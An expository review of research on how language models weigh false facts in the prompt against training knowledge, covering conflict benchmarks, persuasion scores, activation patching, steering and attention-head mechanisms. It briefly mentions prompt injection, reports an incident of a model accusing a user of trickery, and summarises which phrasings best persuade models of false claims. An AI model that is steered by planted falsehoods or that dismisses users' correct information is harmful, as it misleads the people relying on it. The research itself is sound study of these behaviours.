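# Context sensitivity in language models: false facts in the prompt, prior knowledge, and the linear direction that shifts the choice between them

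## Two sources for one answer

Context sensitivity is the degree to which a language model's answer depends on the text in its prompt rather than on what the model learned in training. It is clearest when the two disagree. A large language model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris", a fact that its training text contained many times. If a false sentence comes before the question, as in "The capital of France is London. What is the capital of France?", models sometimes repeat "London" from the prompt and sometimes answer "Paris" from training.

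In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) used this example to study how a model chooses between the two sources. They proposed that a single direction in the model's internal activations controls which one it uses. Other researchers have since compared, extended and disputed that proposal.

"Context" means text the prompt supplies before the question. "Prior knowledge" means facts the model learned in training and stores in its weights, the numbers that make up the network. Many papers call this parametric knowledge or memory. So London is the context answer and Paris is the prior answer.

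### Kinds of knowledge conflict

In a knowledge conflict, the context and prior knowledge support different answers to the same question. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, formalised the idea with a method for creating such conflicts. They start with a question, its answer and a passage that contains the answer, then replace the answer with a substitute wherever it appears in the passage. For example, a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917 becomes one stating that it declared war on Taiwan. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, a model should answer "Taiwan" if it relies on the passage, and will answer "Germany" if it falls back on its training.

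Whether a prompt creates a conflict depends on the model. If a small model never learned the capital of Burkina Faso, a false sentence about it creates no conflict, because the model has no other answer. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) therefore advise researchers, in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, to test each model only on facts it has learned. The definition also doesn't specify which source is right. The prompt is wrong in the London example, but many prompts are right where the model's memory is wrong.

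The survey by Xu and colleagues distinguishes this conflict between context and memory from two other kinds of knowledge conflict. The first is between documents in the prompt, as when a search returns one current web page and one outdated one. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) sorts these conflicts into six types: misinformation, inferential, temporal, granularity, perspective and ambiguity. The second is between facts in the model's weights, which can be inconsistent even without misleading context. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) give the example of a person whose biographies in the training text name two different universities, so the model may name either one depending on the prompt. They trace such inconsistencies to noise and bias in the training data, imperfect edits to facts in a trained model, and randomness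 in how models pick words.

Some facts are more prone to that last problem than others. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, distinguishes static facts, which have one version, from temporal facts, which change over time, and disputable facts, which depend on viewpoint. The capital of France is clearly a static fact, so the prior answer is not in doubt. This makes it a clean test case, but also an unusually easy one.

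### Why neither source should always win

A model's memory goes out of date. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of "Argentina are the world champions", which was true in men's football from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 World Cup final. A model with older training data will still have Argentina as champions, and a user who puts the new result in the prompt wants the model to use it.

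Models do not always follow the prompt when it conflicts with their training data. Google's Gemini 3 had training data only through 2024. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it offline in November 2025, its replies denied that the year was 2025 and accused him of trickery, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that this happened a day before the model's release. The same response would have been right if Karpathy had been lying about the date.

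A model does better to rely on its memory when the context is wrong. In May 2024 a search engine that used a language model told users to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat a rock a day. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, note that both answers were faithful to the pages the system had retrieved, a forum joke and a satirical article. Relying on context is riskier still when an attacker has planted false statements or instructions in text the model will read, a technique known as prompt injection.

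Questions about a single document can require both the prompt and the model's prior knowledge. Minder and colleagues imagine a user who gives a model a newspaper opinion piece and asks for its main argument. The answer should come almost entirely from the article. If the user then asks for criticisms of the argument, the model needs what it knows about the issue from elsewhere, because the article may confidently state misleading claims. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) makes the same point about types of task. Copying a sentence out of a passage takes almost no prior knowledge, while writing a literature review requires combining background knowledge with findings newer than the model's training.

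Could a designer still pick one rule and live with the errors? Pham Van and Tran have a neat argument against it. Score an answer +1 if it is right, −1 if it is wrong, and 0 if the system declines to answer. Let π be the share of contexts that are right in some deployment. A rule that takes no account of π has the expected score

S(π) = π · S(1) + (1 − π) · S(0),

where S(1) is its average score on right contexts and S(0) its average on wrong ones. This is a straight line in π. A system that always copies the context scores 2π − 1. Suppose a second system always answers from memory, and its memory is right on 70% of the questions; it scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 whatever the context contains. If 90% of contexts are right, copying wins by 0.8 to 0.4. If only half are right, copying scores 0 and memory wins. The lines cross at π = 0.7, and a system that knew π could switch rules there and never do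 worse than either.

Measuring how strongly the two sources disagree does not help in choosing between them, because the disagreement can be just as strong whether the context or the memory is wrong. The argument makes the simplifying assumption that deployments differ only in how often the context is right, but more complicated differences seem unlikely to make a rule fixed in advance work.

The right amount of context sensitivity depends on the use, and Augenstein considers the question of when context should overwrite memory still underexplored. Minder and colleagues conclude that users should be able to set how sensitive a model is to context. The obvious way is to add an instruction to the prompt, such as "Ignore the context" or "Only listen to the context", which they call the intent. A more invasive way is to change the choice inside the network, which requires some idea of what the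 network is doing.

### How the network produces an answer

The models discussed here are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of how they work. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, appends it to the text and runs the transformer again.

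Whether the model answers Paris or London therefore depends on the scores, called logits, that it gives each possible next token at the end of the prompt. It turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If "Paris" had a logit of 3, "London" had 2 and no other token mattered, Paris would get e³/(e³ + e²), or about 73%. Raising London's logit by 2 would swap the percentages, so a modest shift in the scores can change the model's answer.

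Those scores come out of a stack of layers. At each token position the network keeps a vector, meaning a list of numbers, usually a few thousand of them. Each layer reads this vector and adds something to it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and they call the numbers inside the network activations.

Each layer has many attention heads, which carry information between positions. At the last token, a head gives a weight to the vector at that position and at each earlier one, then adds a transformed mixture of them to the last token's vector. If a head put most of its weight on "London", it would add information about London to the vector the model uses to predict the answer.

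An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called a feed-forward block, processes one position at a time. In one common picture, it acts as a lookup table. Part of the block detects patterns in the vector, and for each detected pattern the block adds a corresponding stored vector to the stream. A block that detected "capital of France" could add a vector that raises the logit of "Paris". Whether real networks divide the work this neatly has to be tested by experiment.

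Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, information written by one layer can remain available much later. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes how attention heads can recover information from an earlier position many layers after the network wrote it there. This additive structure also lets a researcher intervene at a single layer and have all the later layers process the change.

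Developers first train a base model, which only learns to predict text. They then train it to follow instructions, which produces an instruct model, the kind used in chatbots. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune either model by training it further on a narrower task. Unlike an instruct model, a base model treats "Ignore the context" as text to continue, not as an instruction.

### Directions, patching and steering

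A vector with thousands of entries is hard to interpret, so researchers look for directions in it. A direction is a vector u of length one. The coordinate of an activation h along u is how far h lies in that direction. To calculate it, we multiply h and u entry by entry and add the results, which gives the dot product h · u. In two dimensions, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (3, 1), the coordinate is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.

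The linear representation hypothesis is the reason to expect such directions to be meaningful. It holds that networks encode human-readable properties as directions, or as small sets of them. The classic example comes from older word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the one for "Madrid" and adding the result to the one for "France" gives a vector close to "Paris", so the difference behaves like a direction for "capital of". Researchers use a similar subtraction, called difference in means, to find a candidate direction for context sensitivity. They average the activations over runs where the model follows the context, then subtract the average over runs where it follows prior knowledge.

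Activation patching tests what a model's output depends on. In this example, two prompts both contain the false sentence about London and the question about France. The source prompt adds "Ignore the context", so the right answer is Paris. The target prompt adds "Only listen to the context", so the right answer is London. Researchers run the model on the source prompt and save an activation, such as the output of one layer's attention heads at the last token. They then run the model on the target prompt, replace the activation at the same spot with the saved one, and let the rest of the network compute as usual. If the answer changes from London to Paris, the saved activation carries information that affects the choice.

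Patching can also be restricted to one direction. Write h for the target activation and s for the source activation. The patched activation is

h − (h · u)u + (s · u)u,

which replaces the coordinate along u and leaves everything at right angles to it alone. With the numbers above and s = (1, 4), the source coordinate is 3.8. The patch moves h from (3, 1) to (3.72, 1.96), whose coordinate is now also 3.8.

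Steering needs no source prompt. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) describes the standard form, in which the researcher picks one layer, sets a strength α by hand, and adds αu to the activation there while the model runs. With α = 2, the activation (3, 1) becomes (4.2, 2.6) and its coordinate rises from 2.6 to 4.6. Because the researcher is free to choose α, a steered coordinate may lie far outside anything that occurs in normal use, whereas a patched coordinate is one that the model produced by itself on some prompt.

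### Three questions about a direction

Suppose someone finds a direction and announces that it controls context sensitivity. The claim could mean several things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the direction can shift the model's choice. We can test this by checking whether changing the coordinate turns Paris into London, and whether the opposite change turns London back into Paris. Both checks are needed because an edit that merely damages the model will also make "Paris" less likely. The output should also still be a sensible answer to the question.

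A good case that the unedited model uses the direction would show that the coordinate along it varies with the choice in ordinary runs, and that cancelling this variation changes the answers. Pushing the activations along the direction can change the answers even if the model doesn't normally use it. A difference in the coordinate between runs where the model answers London and runs where it answers Paris isn't enough either. Ferrando and colleagues stress that a classifier may read a property off a network's activations with high accuracy although the network never uses that information. Interventions can also mislead, because later components may react to an edit, sometimes by compensating for it.

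It is unclear whether the direction carries over to other tasks. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes how the effect of steering in general can vary with the concept, the wording of the prompt, the dataset and the layer. A direction found with capital cities and explicit intents might track the choice between context and prior knowledge wherever it arises, or only something narrower, such as whether to obey an instruction about the context. If it tracks only the latter, it would be of little use to the reader of the newspaper article, who gives no such instruction and whose question has no one-word answer.

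## How often models follow a false fact, and what changes it

Two well-known studies got conflicting results on how often a model follows a false statement in its prompt. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models often kept the answer they had learned in training, while Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that models usually gave it up. The differences between the two experiments explain a good deal about what makes a model favor its prompt or its training.

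### Swapped words and fluent passages

Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a Google model, on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. They then applied their substitution method to questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. The model rarely gave the substitute answer in more than half of cases. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and a version fine-tuned on questions about news articles did so in up to 75%. Many of the remaining replies matched neither answer.

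To summarise such results they defined the memorisation ratio,

M = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers),

which ignores all other replies. A model that gives the original answer 20% of the time, the substitute 50% and something else 30% has a ratio of 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. T5's ratio was close to that, at 29.5%, on questions from its own fine-tuning data. On new questions whose answers had never come up in fine-tuning, it was only 1.5%. So T5 mostly ignored the passage when it had recently practised the very answer that the passage contradicted. Size mattered too. Going from 60 million parameters to 11 billion raised the ratio from under 15% to at least 50% on the practised answers.

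Xie and colleagues tested eight models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They asked each model a question with no context and had it write out the background to its answer. They kept the question only if the model gave the same answer again after reading its own background text. ChatGPT then wrote a fluent passage supporting a different answer. One passage describes Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, cites the government's official website and places the royal palace in Néma. The models chose among their original answer, the false answer and "uncertain".

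Models usually gave the false answer. When the prompt contained two false passages and none contradicting them, the memorisation ratio on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works drawn from Wikidata, was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. Across all eight models it ranged from 1.7% to 15.8%. Models followed the false passages less often on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning, where the ratio reached 44.9% for one small model, Vicuna-7B.

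When Xie and colleagues tried the older word-swapping method on the same models, the models often kept their own answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. For example, given the altered text "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. The difference between the two studies therefore can't come only from the models, and the form of the false text matters a lot.

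Xie and colleagues attribute this to coherence, which is plausible, but their fluent passages differ from the swapped ones in several ways at once. The Néma passage names the false capital twice, gives reasons and cites an official source. The Washington text has none of these features and still contains a strong clue to the true answer. The experiment shows the combined effect of these differences, but not the effect of each one.

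Models give the answer from memory more often when the prompt also contains a passage supporting it. With one passage for each answer, the memorisation ratio on PopQA rose to 43.0% for ChatGPT and 65.4% for GPT-4. GPT-4 still gave its answer from memory about half the time when the prompt contained two false passages and only one supporting that answer. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the model had written the supporting passage itself, so part of the preference may be for familiar wording.

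In this setting, cutting the false passage down to the bare answer reduced how often ChatGPT chose that answer from 56.7% to 18.8%. Cutting down the passage that supported its memory made almost no difference. The order of the passages also mattered, but its effect varied by model. Llama 2 7B had a ratio of 33.3% when the passage supporting its memory came first and 82.8% when it came last, while GPT-4 hardly reacted to the order.

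### Measuring a shift that doesn't change the answer

A false sentence can make a model much less sure of Paris without making it say London. Counting answers misses this. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two scores that use the probabilities of all the possible answers instead. The persuasion score of a context c for a question q is

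ψ(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) · log [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ],

where the sum runs over answers a. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Suppose only two answers are possible, and the false sentence lowers the probability of Paris from 0.9 to 0.2. London then rises from 0.1 to 0.8. With logarithms to base 2, the score is

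0.2 · log₂(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 · log₂(0.8/0.1) ≈ −0.43 + 2.40 = 1.97 bits.

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 1.36 nats for the same shift. A context that changes nothing scores zero. Swapping the two distributions in the formula would change the example's score to 1.65 bits.

The susceptibility score describes a question. It is the average persuasion score over the contexts that might come before it, weighted by how likely each one is:

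χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) · ψ(c, q).

In the formal definition, the baseline p(a | q) is the average of the model's answer probabilities over those contexts. If one context in eight is the London sentence and the other seven leave the model certain of Paris, the average probability of Paris is 1/8 × 0.2 + 7/8 × 1 = 0.9, the same baseline as before. Each of those seven contexts scores log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits. The susceptibility is the average score, 1/8 × 1.97 + 7/8 × 0.15 ≈ 0.38 bits. Learning which context the model was given would therefore reduce uncertainty about its answer by 0.38 bits on average.

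Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues computed these scores for six models from Pythia, an open family built for research, using 122 kinds of fact with 50 real and 50 invented entities for each. Contexts that mentioned the entity in the question were more persuasive than contexts that didn't. Adding "Definitely" to the false sentence tended to make it more persuasive for yes–no questions but not for open ones. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, susceptibility was significantly lower for real entities than for invented ones in 73 of the 122 kinds of open question. Susceptibility was rarely very high for facts that were common in the training text, but it varied widely for uncommon ones. Its overall correlation with frequency was modest, at −0.23.

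The persuasion score only roughly predicts whether a model will follow a context. In the same model, contexts that led it to give the context's answer scored significantly higher than the others for 59% of the open question types, but only 34% of the yes–no types. This may be partly because the score doesn't reflect which answer a context favors, so a sentence that made the model answer "Rome" could score as highly as one that made it answer "London".

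Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, fix this by choosing a target answer first. In the simplest version, their targeted persuasion score is just the change in the target's probability:

p(target | c, q) − p(target | q).

In the running example, the score is 0.8 − 0.1 = +0.7 towards London and −0.7 towards Paris. A fuller version also counts partial movement towards the target. If the target is a film rating of 9 on a scale from 0 to 9, a context that moves a model from predicting 1 with certainty to predicting 8 with certainty covers seven of the nine steps and scores about 0.78, although the probability of a 9 is still zero.

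Using this score, Nguyen and colleagues found contexts that greatly raised the false answer's probability without making it the model's top answer. They also found that contradictory information had more effect at the start or end of a long context than in the middle, a pattern that wasn't visible from the top answers alone.

### What happens after the model has answered

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that researchers had been comparing three different situations as if they were the same. A model may receive a false statement alone, receive one after giving its own answer, or receive an instruction about which source to use. To compare these situations, Jeripity Venkata gave five models 450 questions from PopQA, each with one false sentence, such as a claim that the wrong person directed a film.

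| Model | Correct with no context (%) | Followed a lone false sentence (%) | Followed it after giving own answer (%) | Followed it when told to use own knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1 | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

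The last column comes from a subset of 100 questions and leaves out replies that matched neither answer.

Claude followed the lone false sentence 99.1% of the time, even though the sentence gave no reasons or source. That rate is as high as any in the fluent-passage experiments, so a long, well-argued passage is evidently not necessary. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap between Longpre's and Xie's results to the incoherence of swapped text, but used only plain assertions and so didn't test that explanation.

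In the next condition, the conversation contained the question, the model's own earlier answer and then a new message with the false sentence. The rate at which Claude followed the false sentence fell to 85.1%. GPT-5.5 followed it 84.0% of the time when its earlier answer appeared as a separate turn, but 98.2% of the time when a single message gave that answer after the words "You said". The new message in the multi-turn version also began with "New source disagrees", so some of the drop may come from that warning and not from the model having committed itself to an answer.

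Well-known facts were harder to overturn. Jeripity Venkata sorted the questions into three equal groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. After giving its own answer, Claude switched to the false one for 95.3% of the obscure subjects and 71.7% of the popular ones. Llama switched for 84.6% and 53.8%, while Gemini's rates were nearly the same, at 96.0% and 94.5%. In a regression, each increase in page views by a factor of about 2.7 lowered the odds of following the false sentence by 31% to 40%, depending on the model. When the false sentence appeared alone, popularity made almost no difference except for Llama.

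Some of this popularity effect may reflect what the models know, which the main regression doesn't control for. The models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without help, so many of the prompts may not have contradicted anything the model knew. In the single-message version, Llama followed the false sentence for 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong without help and 56.6% of those it had got right.

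Popularity may also be the wrong predictor when facts change over time. Augenstein reports that context persuaded models less on facts that change regularly than on fixed ones, and that whether a fact changes predicted resistance better than popularity did. This is awkward because changing facts are the ones a model most needs to update. Jeripity Venkata looked for the same effect using the number of edits to each subject's Wikidata entry and found none. But most of those 450 questions concern stable facts, such as a book's author, for which the number of edits is a poor indicator of whether the answer has changed.

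The instruction had the largest effect in the study. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence every time. When told to answer from their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed it in 6% to 12% of cases, while Llama and DeepSeek still followed it in more than half. The second instruction also included a warning that the document might contain errors, so this test can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the command. The subject's popularity still had some effect under this instruction. Llama followed the false sentence for 55.9% of the obscure subjects and 27.3% of the popular ones.

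### Size, frequency, filler and wording

In September 2026 Fouilhé and colleagues published tests of 31 open models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. Their main experiment used 47,299 prompts, each with a false sentence about a country's capital followed by a question about that capital. They gave every model plain text to continue, without the formatting that chatbots normally receive.

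Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, as Longpre and colleagues had found with T5. The rank correlation between model size and how often models gave the memorised answer was 0.53 across all six kinds of fact tested. Small models knew fewer of the facts, though. The Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name a single author in the set of books even without a false sentence in the prompt. Capitals are a fairer test because models above about 1.4 billion parameters knew at least 85% of them, and the correlation for capitals was still 0.48.

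Despite the false sentence, 17 of the 31 models gave the true capital clearly more often for countries whose names are common in ordinary text. The largest Pythia model gave it for 10.9% of prompts about the rarest tenth of countries and 74.5% of prompts about the most common tenth. Two of the larger Qwen3 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did not show this pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these two models had seen enough text to firmly store facts about even rarely mentioned countries, or that the study's word-frequency list poorly reflects the real training data. Alternatively, the 14-billion-parameter model may show no pattern because, with this prompt, it gave the true capital at most 2.4% of the time in any group of countries, so frequency could have little effect.

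A fluent passage of about 120 tokens supporting the false answer raised context-following in all 31 models compared with the bare sentence. The median rise was 19 percentage points, and the largest was 57. This supports Xie and colleagues' finding on a much wider set of models. But simply stating the false sentence twice also raised context-following in the Pythia models, to between 85% and 97%. A fluent passage may therefore work partly because it repeats the false answer.

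Irrelevant text had less predictable effects. Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens about plant cells between the false sentence and the question, and context-following in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model rose from 29% to 93%. Moving this text before the false sentence, so that the false sentence came right before the question, lowered the figure to 41%. It should have risen if the model simply favoured the most recent text. Other model families often showed the opposite effect to Pythia, and in one Ministral-3 model the same filler cut context-following by 38.8 percentage points.

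The researchers also tested denials of the false fact, such as "The capital of Poland is not London". The smallest Pythia model in the study chose the wrong city 96% of the time after the original claim and 97% after the denial. In the largest Pythia model, the denial cut the figure from 51% to 9%. The smallest model seems to have copied the city regardless of the "not", so apparent trust in the context may, in a very small model, be only a tendency to repeat names.

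The wording of the question mattered most. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false sentence fixed and compared five ways of asking for the capital. With question-and-answer labels, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model never gave the memorised capital. When the prompt instead ended with the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the model gave the memorised capital 95.0% of the time. This difference of 95.0 percentage points was the largest effect of phrasing across all 31 models. Their abstract puts the largest effect at 80 points, but that figure appears to come from a test on the Pythia models alone, which found swings of at least 80 points.

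Training after the base stage had no consistent effect. On average, the further-trained Qwen3 models gave memorised answers 12.7 points less often than their base versions. Ministral-3's instruct models gave them 20.9 points more often, and its reasoning models 5.0 points less often. Some individual differences were much larger. On book authors, the rate fell by 59.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and rose by 61.6 points for the Ministral-3 instruct model of the same size. The tests used plain text prompts and very short replies, which is not how people use instruct or reasoning models, so the results may be a poor guide to how the same models behave in a chatbot.

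Fouilhé and colleagues also looked at where in the network the preference shows up. They used the logit lens, a technique that takes the network's last step, which turns the final vector into token scores, and applies it early, to the residual stream after each layer. For layer ℓ they computed the gap

Δ(ℓ) = log P(context answer) − log P(prior answer)

and averaged it over 500 prompts. In every family the gap opened up decisively only in the second half of the layers. Earlier layers may already hold the information that settles the matter in a form that the last step can't read, so the result gives a date for when the preference becomes visible and not for when the network forms it.

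### How the false belief is expressed

People usually express false beliefs indirectly, for example by asking "Isn't London the capital of France?" or mentioning that a brother thinks so. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) put 3,462 false facts into 19 such forms and tested them on 18 models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families. They used only facts that the model answered correctly without context, and dropped two models that answered too few correctly. A model counted as following the false belief only if it answered no when asked whether Paris was the capital and yes when asked whether London was, so a general tendency to answer no would not count.

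The most persuasive forms included commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", formal language, emotional appeals, appeals to an authority such as the World Factbook, and sentences phrased as if for a child. The least persuasive included claims weakened with "might", reports of what someone else believes, rhetorical questions and counterfactuals. Whether citing an authority changes a model's internal choice of source is a separate question, discussed later.

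Several of these differences are desirable. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" doesn't assert that London is the capital, so Paris is still the right answer. "Suppose London is the capital of France" was one of the more persuasive forms, but a model that then answers London may only be following the instruction to suppose it. A test that scores every form the same way can't distinguish following a hypothetical from being misled by a false claim.

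The study's results match Fouilhé and colleagues' finding that larger models tend to follow context less, at least in the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The Qwen3 instruct models followed it at a high rate at every size. Instruct models generally followed false beliefs less than base models or about as much, but the 8-billion Qwen3 instruct model followed them 18.1 points more than its base version. Qwen3 was also the family where Fouilhé and colleagues found that later training pushed models towards the context. Because the two tests are quite different, their agreement suggests that the family difference is real.

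The FaithEval benchmark (Ming et al., ICLR 2025) scores an answer as correct when it follows the context. According to *aiXamine* (2025), it has 4,992 pairs of questions and contexts, and the contexts are of three kinds. Some don't contain the answer, and the model should reply that it is unknown. Others contain documents that disagree, and the model should point out the conflict. The rest contradict common sense or world knowledge, and the model should give the false answer that the context supports. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that models struggle most with the third kind and often answer from common sense instead.

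That is hard to reconcile with Claude following a false sentence 99.1% of the time, unless the kind of fact matters. Naming the wrong film director contradicts a single fact that the model may not have learned, while a claim against common sense contradicts much of what it has learned. Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern when they read 50 cases in which models had resisted a fluent false passage. Many involved common-sense questions, and others had ambiguous passages or leading questions. FaithEval would count resistance in such cases as a failure, though a user who had pasted in a hoax would want the model to resist it.

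Nearly all of these experiments use deliberately planted false statements. Augenstein and colleagues compared such tests with documents retrieved for checking real claims. They found that the retrieved documents rarely conflict with a model's knowledge, and that made-up examples exaggerate how often models reject what they read. The percentages above describe what happens when a conflict arises, but don't measure how often conflicts arise.

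### Is context sensitivity a trait of the model?

Which model follows a false fact more often depends on the test, so neither DeepSeek nor Claude is consistently the more stubborn one. After giving their own answers, DeepSeek adopted the false one 53.4% of the time and Claude 85.1%. About a quarter of DeepSeek's replies gave neither answer, but excluding those would raise its rate to only about 72%. When the models were told to rely on their own knowledge, the order reversed, and DeepSeek followed the false sentence 70.8% of the time and Claude 7.6%.

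Some differences between models do persist. Llama 3 models followed context less than Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models of similar size across most ways of expressing a belief, and larger models rely more on memory in most families. These tendencies are small compared with the effect that changing the prompt can have on one model. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and context is not a stable property of a model. Their best evidence is that the same Qwen3 model gave the memorised capital 0% of the time with one question and 95% with another.

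A percentage for context sensitivity therefore applies only to a particular combination of model and prompt. This also means that training can't have set a fixed balance between context and prior knowledge in the weights. The network must compute from each prompt how much the context will count.

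## How the network computes the two answers

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers worked out roughly what happens inside a network that reads "The capital of France is London" and then has to name the capital. Much of the evidence comes from small models such as GPT-2 (2019), so the results from before 2025 are mainly of historical interest, although later work on context sensitivity builds on them.

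The network first retrieves the stored fact. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier research on this step. A 2022 study traced factual information in GPT-2 to MLP blocks in the middle layers. A 2023 study found that MLP blocks in early layers add related facts to the vectors at the subject's tokens, so the vector at "France" comes to hold information about Paris.

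Attention heads then carry this information to the last position, where the model predicts the answer. In GPT-2 small, two heads move the country's name there, according to *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024). One of them can also turn some country names into capitals by itself, so retrieval doesn't happen only in MLP blocks.

Other heads copy "London" from the prompt. The best-known kind, the induction head, attends to the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current text and raises that word's score. If the prompt contains "The capital of France is London" and later repeats "The capital of France is", an induction head raises the score of "London".

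### Crediting a head with an answer

There are two common ways to decide which answer a head promotes. The first uses the logit lens to read the head's output o as token scores. Leaving aside a rescaling step, this means taking its dot product with a vector that the network stores for each token:

credit = o · w(Paris) − o · w(London),

where w(Paris) and w(London) are the stored vectors for those tokens. If o = (2, 1), w(Paris) = (1, 0.5) and w(London) = (0, 1), the head adds 2.5 to the score of Paris and 1 to that of London. Its credit is +1.5 towards Paris.

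This method misses indirect effects. A head that only passes information to a later head may appear to contribute nothing, even if the answer depends on it. The second method is to change the head's output and see how the answer changes. Multiplying the output by zero removes it, a factor above one strengthens it, and a negative factor reverses it. The change in the answer includes all indirect effects, which makes it harder to tell what the head itself was doing.

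### One head for capitals

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used both methods on Pythia-1.4b, which has 384 heads. They paired countries with the capitals of other countries to make 62,992 prompts like the London one. They computed each head's credit on a sample of 200 prompts, half of which the model had answered from memory and half from the context, and looked for heads that consistently favoured one answer. They then scaled the best candidates and kept one "memory head" and one "context head".

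The memory head had a large effect in one direction. Multiplying its output by −0.7 raised the share of context answers from 26% to 86.2% and cut memorised answers from 43% to 4%. It also removed the model's tendency to give the context answer less often when the country or the false capital was common in its training text. But a factor of −0.7 reverses the head's usual output, so the experiment shows how much the head can change the answer, not how much it normally contributes.

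Strengthening the memory head raised the share of memorised answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that MLP blocks hold much of the stored knowledge, in which case scaling attention may not be enough to retrieve it.

The memory head seems to deal with geography rather than with memory in general. When they broke its output down into its main directions and read each as tokens, many of the tokens were geographical. They then tried the same scaling on CounterFact, a collection of facts on many subjects, each with a false alternative. Both memorised and context answers became less common, and more replies matched neither.

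### Suppressing the false answer

Ortu and colleagues built 10,000 prompts from CounterFact, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small completed 96% of them with the false answer. Attention blocks contributed more to this than MLP blocks, and nearly all the competition between the true and false answers took place after the fifth of the model's 12 layers.

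Two heads accounted for about 70% of the total push towards the true answer. They attended mainly to "Google" and lowered its score, rather than attending to "iPhone" and raising the score of "Apple", as one would expect. So when GPT-2 gave the true answer, it was largely because these heads had suppressed the copied one. Removing both heads cut the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

Ortu and colleagues then made these two heads give five times as much attention to the false word, which raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%. This method increased answers from memory much more than Yu and colleagues' method did, perhaps because it weakens the false answer without having to strengthen recall.

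A replication by Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, makes the finding look less general. It confirmed the main results on both models but found problems with the prompts. Without the false sentence, GPT-2 gave the true answer to only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, so almost half contained no real conflict. Over half of the prompts came from two categories, cars and computers, and a model can answer many of these without recalling anything because the product's name begins with the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007".

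With properly filtered prompts, strengthening the two heads still raised GPT-2's true answers from 5% to 46%, but the true answer became the more common one in only three subject categories. Rewriting the second sentence as a question raised true answers to about 50% without changing the heads. In the much newer Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found no comparable small set of heads, and their best interventions raised true answers only from 15% to 22%. Llama may distribute this computation over more heads, or reading head outputs as token scores may fail to find the important ones.

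### Removing heads in both directions

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) switched off MLP or attention blocks in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a few layers at a time, and measured how much the probability of the model's answer changed. MLP blocks mattered most in early layers, and attention to earlier words mattered most in middle and late ones.

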